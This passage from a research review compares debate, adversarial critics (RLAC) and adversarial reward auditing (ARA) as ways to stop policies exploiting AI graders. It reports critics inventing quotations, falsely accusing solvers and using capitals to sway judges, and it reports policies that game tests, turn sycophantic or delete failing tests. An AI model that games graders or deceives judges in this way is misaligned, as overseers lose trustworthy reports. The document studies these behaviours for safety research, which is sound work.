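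With debate, the solver didn't develop these habits. It still took unjustified shortcuts, but the critic often caught them. In one case, the solver found the minimum of an expression by assuming that a variable could reach a certain value. The critic pointed out that at that value, an equation that needed three positive roots would have only one real root, and the judge ruled against the solver.

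Two simpler changes to the judge-only method made it worse. When the judge chose between two solutions, the policy exploited the judge faster. When the solver had to write short, numbered steps, accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster.

### The critic learns to exploit the judge

In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critic's replies grew much longer and it won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long critiques. Accuracy then collapsed, probably because the critic's wins left the solver with almost no reward for either right or wrong answers, so the solver could no longer learn the difference.

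Limits of 50, 100 or 150 words prevented the collapse, but the critic still tried to sway the judge by using bold type and capitals and insisting that the solution contained a catastrophic error. It also raised trivial objections, such as whether a problem referred to real or complex numbers. At 150 words, the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated the debate, although accuracy stayed stable. Limits this short may leave too little room to explain a subtle mistake.

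Instructions did little to change this. One prompt told the critic to put the truth first and confirm correct solutions, and another told it to make the strongest case against the solver, but after training the critic behaved the same way under both. The solver also learned to ignore a prompt that told it to give wrong answers, and reached about the same peak accuracy as without the prompt.

The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than fifty words. The critic began to invent quotations and falsely claim that the solver had misread the problem. Letting the solver reply helped, even though its replies were also full of capital letters and accusations. With that extra turn, accuracy was nearly as high as in ordinary debate with the normal judge.

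A reply brought no benefit with the normal judge. *When does debate help a weak judge?* also found no benefit from replies, in debates where the critic was free to agree with the solver. An extra turn may therefore be worth adding only when the judge is very weak.

Wells and colleagues ran a similar experiment with a Qwen3 model and easier mathematics problems. The solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the Qwen3 model could already solve and judge most of those problems, which left the critic little of substance to learn. But they expect a critic trained by debate to exploit the judge unless the trainer restricts the critic. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) calls the exploitation of judges an open challenge and tests panels of judges as a possible remedy.

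### A critic that has to name a checkable fault

Another option is to have an external validator decide instead of the judge. *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Critic, in which the critic names one specific fault that an answer is likely to have, such as a wrong date in a biography or an input that breaks a program. The validator then checks whether the fault is real. If it is, the critic gets a reward of 1 and the policy gets 0. If not, the rewards are reversed. A false criticism therefore earns the critic nothing, however confident it sounds, unless the validator makes a mistake.

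The method rests on the fact that an answer is fully correct only if its worst part is. Write R(s, a, c) = 1 if answer a to prompt s meets criterion c, and 0 if it doesn't. Training then looks for

max over policies, min over critics, of the average of R(s, a, c).

If one of the 30 facts in a biography is false, checking one fact at random has a 1 in 30 chance of finding it. A perfect critic would always point to the false fact, so one check would be enough.

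For biographies, the validator is FactScore, which automatically checks claims against Wikipedia. The table gives results for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy that wrote eight sentences about each person.

| Training | Correct facts | Wrong facts | Share correct | Checks during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | 12.0 | 65.3% | none |
| Reward model | 23.3 | 8.9 | 72.3% | none |
| Every fact checked | 25.1 | 3.8 | 86.7% | 439,000 |
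| RLAC | 24.3 | 3.0 | 88.9% | 77,000 |

RLAC was slightly more accurate than checking every fact and used less than a fifth as many checks. Its accuracy first slipped to 64.1% while the critic was still learning to find real errors. The final test also used FactScore, so a policy that had learned to exploit the validator's mistakes would have scored well on it too.

Wu and colleagues also tested a critic that doesn't learn. With a 4-billion-parameter policy, this frozen critic led to a slightly higher share of correct facts than a trained one (82.5% against 81.7%). But the policy achieved this by writing less, with 17.8 correct facts per biography instead of 21.6.

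On programming problems, the share of the frozen critic's tests that exposed real errors fell from 42.3% to 33.9% over three rounds, while the trained critic's share stayed above 39%. Training the critic had only a small effect on the programs. On HumanEval, a set of 164 problems, the policy solved 91.5% before training, 92.1% after training with the frozen critic, and 93.3% after training with the trained critic, a difference of two problems between the critics.

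RLAC needs a reliable way to check each fault the critic might name, such as looking up a date of birth on Wikipedia. No comparable source exists for checking whether a counselling reply was tactful.

### An auditor trained against a model that looks for exploits

*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) presents ARA, a method for finding the grader's flaws before the main training run begins. ARA keeps the reward model frozen and trains two opponents, a hacker and an auditor. The hacker is a language model trained to earn high scores from the reward model. The auditor is a small network that uses the reward model's internal activations to estimate the probability A that an answer is genuinely good.

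The hacker's reward is

reward model's score + 0.5 × log A

minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model. If the auditor gives an answer a probability of 0.9, the hacker loses about 0.05. At 0.1 it loses 1.15, so it has to find exploits that the auditor also misses.

The auditor's examples of good answers are ones that people preferred in the original preference data, and the researchers checked these against a measure of success for each task. The examples of exploits come from the hacker. Since some of the hacker's answers may simply be good, the researchers select them with the score

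(1 − C) × G.

G measures how far the hacker's answer outscores the one people preferred, as a multiple of the gap between the preferred and rejected answers' scores. If the preferred answer scores 2, the rejected one 1 and the hacker's 4, G is 2. C is close to 1 if, in the reward model's activations, the hacker's answer differs from the rejected one in the same way as the preferred answer does. If C is 0.9, combining it with G gives 0.2, and the hacker's answer is probably just good. If C is 0.1, the result is 1.8, and the answer is probably an exploit.

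In the second stage, the auditor is frozen too, and a new policy trains on

reward model's score × A^γ

with γ set to 2 or 3. This is a gate with a sliding scale. In a test on high-scoring answers, the auditor gave genuine ones an average probability of 0.89 and exploits 0.21. With γ at 2, an answer at 0.89 keeps 79% of its reward and one at 0.21 keeps 4%. The reward model's own scores barely separated the two groups (0.91 and 0.89). The genuine answers in this test came from the same collection as the auditor's training examples, which may have made it easier.

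These are the results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Sycophancy here means giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees.

| Measure | Before reinforcement learning | Reward model alone | Reward model retrained on the hacker's answers | ARA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 34.1% | 67.6% | 43.1% | 36.4% |
| Helpfulness | 44.8 | 79.2 | 70.4 | 78.6 |
| Summary length (tokens) | 142 | 341 | 184 | 157 |
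| Programs that game the tests | 3.8% | 56.9% | 32.3% | 18.4% |
| Programs that pass hidden tests | 31.6% | 37.1% | 36.8% | 38.4% |

ARA removed most of the exploitation with almost no loss of usefulness. Retraining the reward model on the same exploits helped less, much as it did in the counselling experiment with Dynalize. But the model still gamed the tests nearly five times as often as it had before reinforcement learning.

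An auditor also works best on the kind of exploit it trained on. One trained on sycophancy lowered the gaming of tests only from 61.3% to 48.2%, while one trained on programs lowered it to 19.6%. Hacking carried over to other tasks more readily than auditing did. Training a hacker only to game tests also raised its rate of sycophancy from 36.2% to 58.7%. An auditor trained for one task therefore may not catch the side effects that hacking has on another.

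### Whether a grader that learns can keep up

In every setup that Kenton and colleagues tried, a policy trained directly on a judge's scores learned to exploit the judge. They suspect that strong optimisation will eventually lead a policy to exploit any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, unless something in the training counteracts this. In debate, the critic has that role. The judge never changes, but the critic shares the solver's weights, so a policy that becomes better at hiding mistakes may also become better at finding them. This approach differs from relying on a judge's initial lead over the policy, which the experiments on school mathematics had already called into question.

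The experiments with frozen critics mostly support this view. RLAC's frozen critic became less effective within three rounds. In preliminary debate runs, frozen critics did no better than the judge alone, so Kenton and colleagues concluded that the critic has to train alongside the solver. Dynalize applies the same idea by rewriting its penalties during training.

The results of *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (Gould, Martin and colleagues, 2026) are less clear. A judge chose among up to 20 attempts at each of ten programming questions. Choosing by the judge alone lowered accuracy. Adding a critic prevented this drop, but optimising the critic as well brought no significant further gain. Ten questions are too few to rule out such a gain, and choosing among 20 attempts optimises against the judge much less than training does.

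ARA's auditor was also frozen during the main run, and exploitation stayed low. Beigi and colleagues argue that the auditor had already faced a stronger opponent, because the hacker was trained specifically to evade it. But the new policy can also earn more by fooling the auditor, and it might still learn how in a long enough run. The results suggest that training a grader against an opponent before freezing it can help it resist exploitation for longer, but they don't show that it can't be exploited.

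A critic may stop improving even when it is free to continue. Kenton and colleagues paired solvers and critics from different points in training to see which side was still getting better. The critic's progress had largely stopped about 25% of the way through the run, and the solver's at about 40%. Accuracy may therefore have plateaued because the two sides' gains offset each other, or because neither was learning much any more.

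A more basic objection is that a grader can adapt only if it has information about which answers are exploits. A policy receives a score for every answer it writes, so it can always get more information about the grader. The grader's information about what people want comes from a limited supply of human judgements. Suppose a coding agent deletes a failing test because the test appears out of date. Whether that is an exploit depends on what the project's owners would accept, and the grader can't learn that by practising against the agent. The critic and the policy could even settle on the same misreading of a task, and nothing in the game would correct them.

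What the policy learns about the grader may also generalize more easily than real skill. In the debate experiments, the gap between rewards on training problems and on held-out ones was much smaller when the rewards came from a judge than when they came from known answers. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge's weaknesses are similar across problems, while mathematical skills are more specific to each one.

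Two of the experiments show how heavily adaptation depends on outside information. When Wu and colleagues replaced the validator's verdicts with random ones, the share of correct facts ended at 60.7%, slightly below the 61.9% before training. Sycophancy ended at 49.2% instead of 36.4% when Beigi and colleagues gave the auditor random examples of exploits. In both cases, the grader's side kept learning but had little useful information to learn from.

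This objection applies less easily to debate, which raised accuracy without using any correct answers in training. One explanation is that the models already had the information they needed. The judge could solve two thirds of the problems, and what counts as a correct answer in mathematics is rarely in doubt. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested debate without training the debaters and found that it helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

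A further experiment by Kenton and colleagues suggests that the judge was the bottleneck. They froze the solver and used the correct answers to train the critic. The critic learned to classify solutions reasonably well when it was rewarded for classifying them correctly, but it improved only slowly when it was rewarded for convincing the judge of the truth, because it struggled to persuade a judge whose verdicts were noisy or hard to change.

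So in mathematics, the fixed judge seems to have been a greater obstacle than a lack of information. This could easily be different for tasks such as writing or open-ended research, where people disagree about what a good answer is. Kenton and colleagues plan to test debate on such tasks, possibly with a stronger judge in place of known answers. However, Liu and colleagues found that a stronger judge can share the training judge's errors. Kenton and colleagues also expect people to design the rules of the debate and audit its results. Those audits could supply some of the missing information, but the experiments by Ye and Benton suggest that this might take thousands of detailed reviews.
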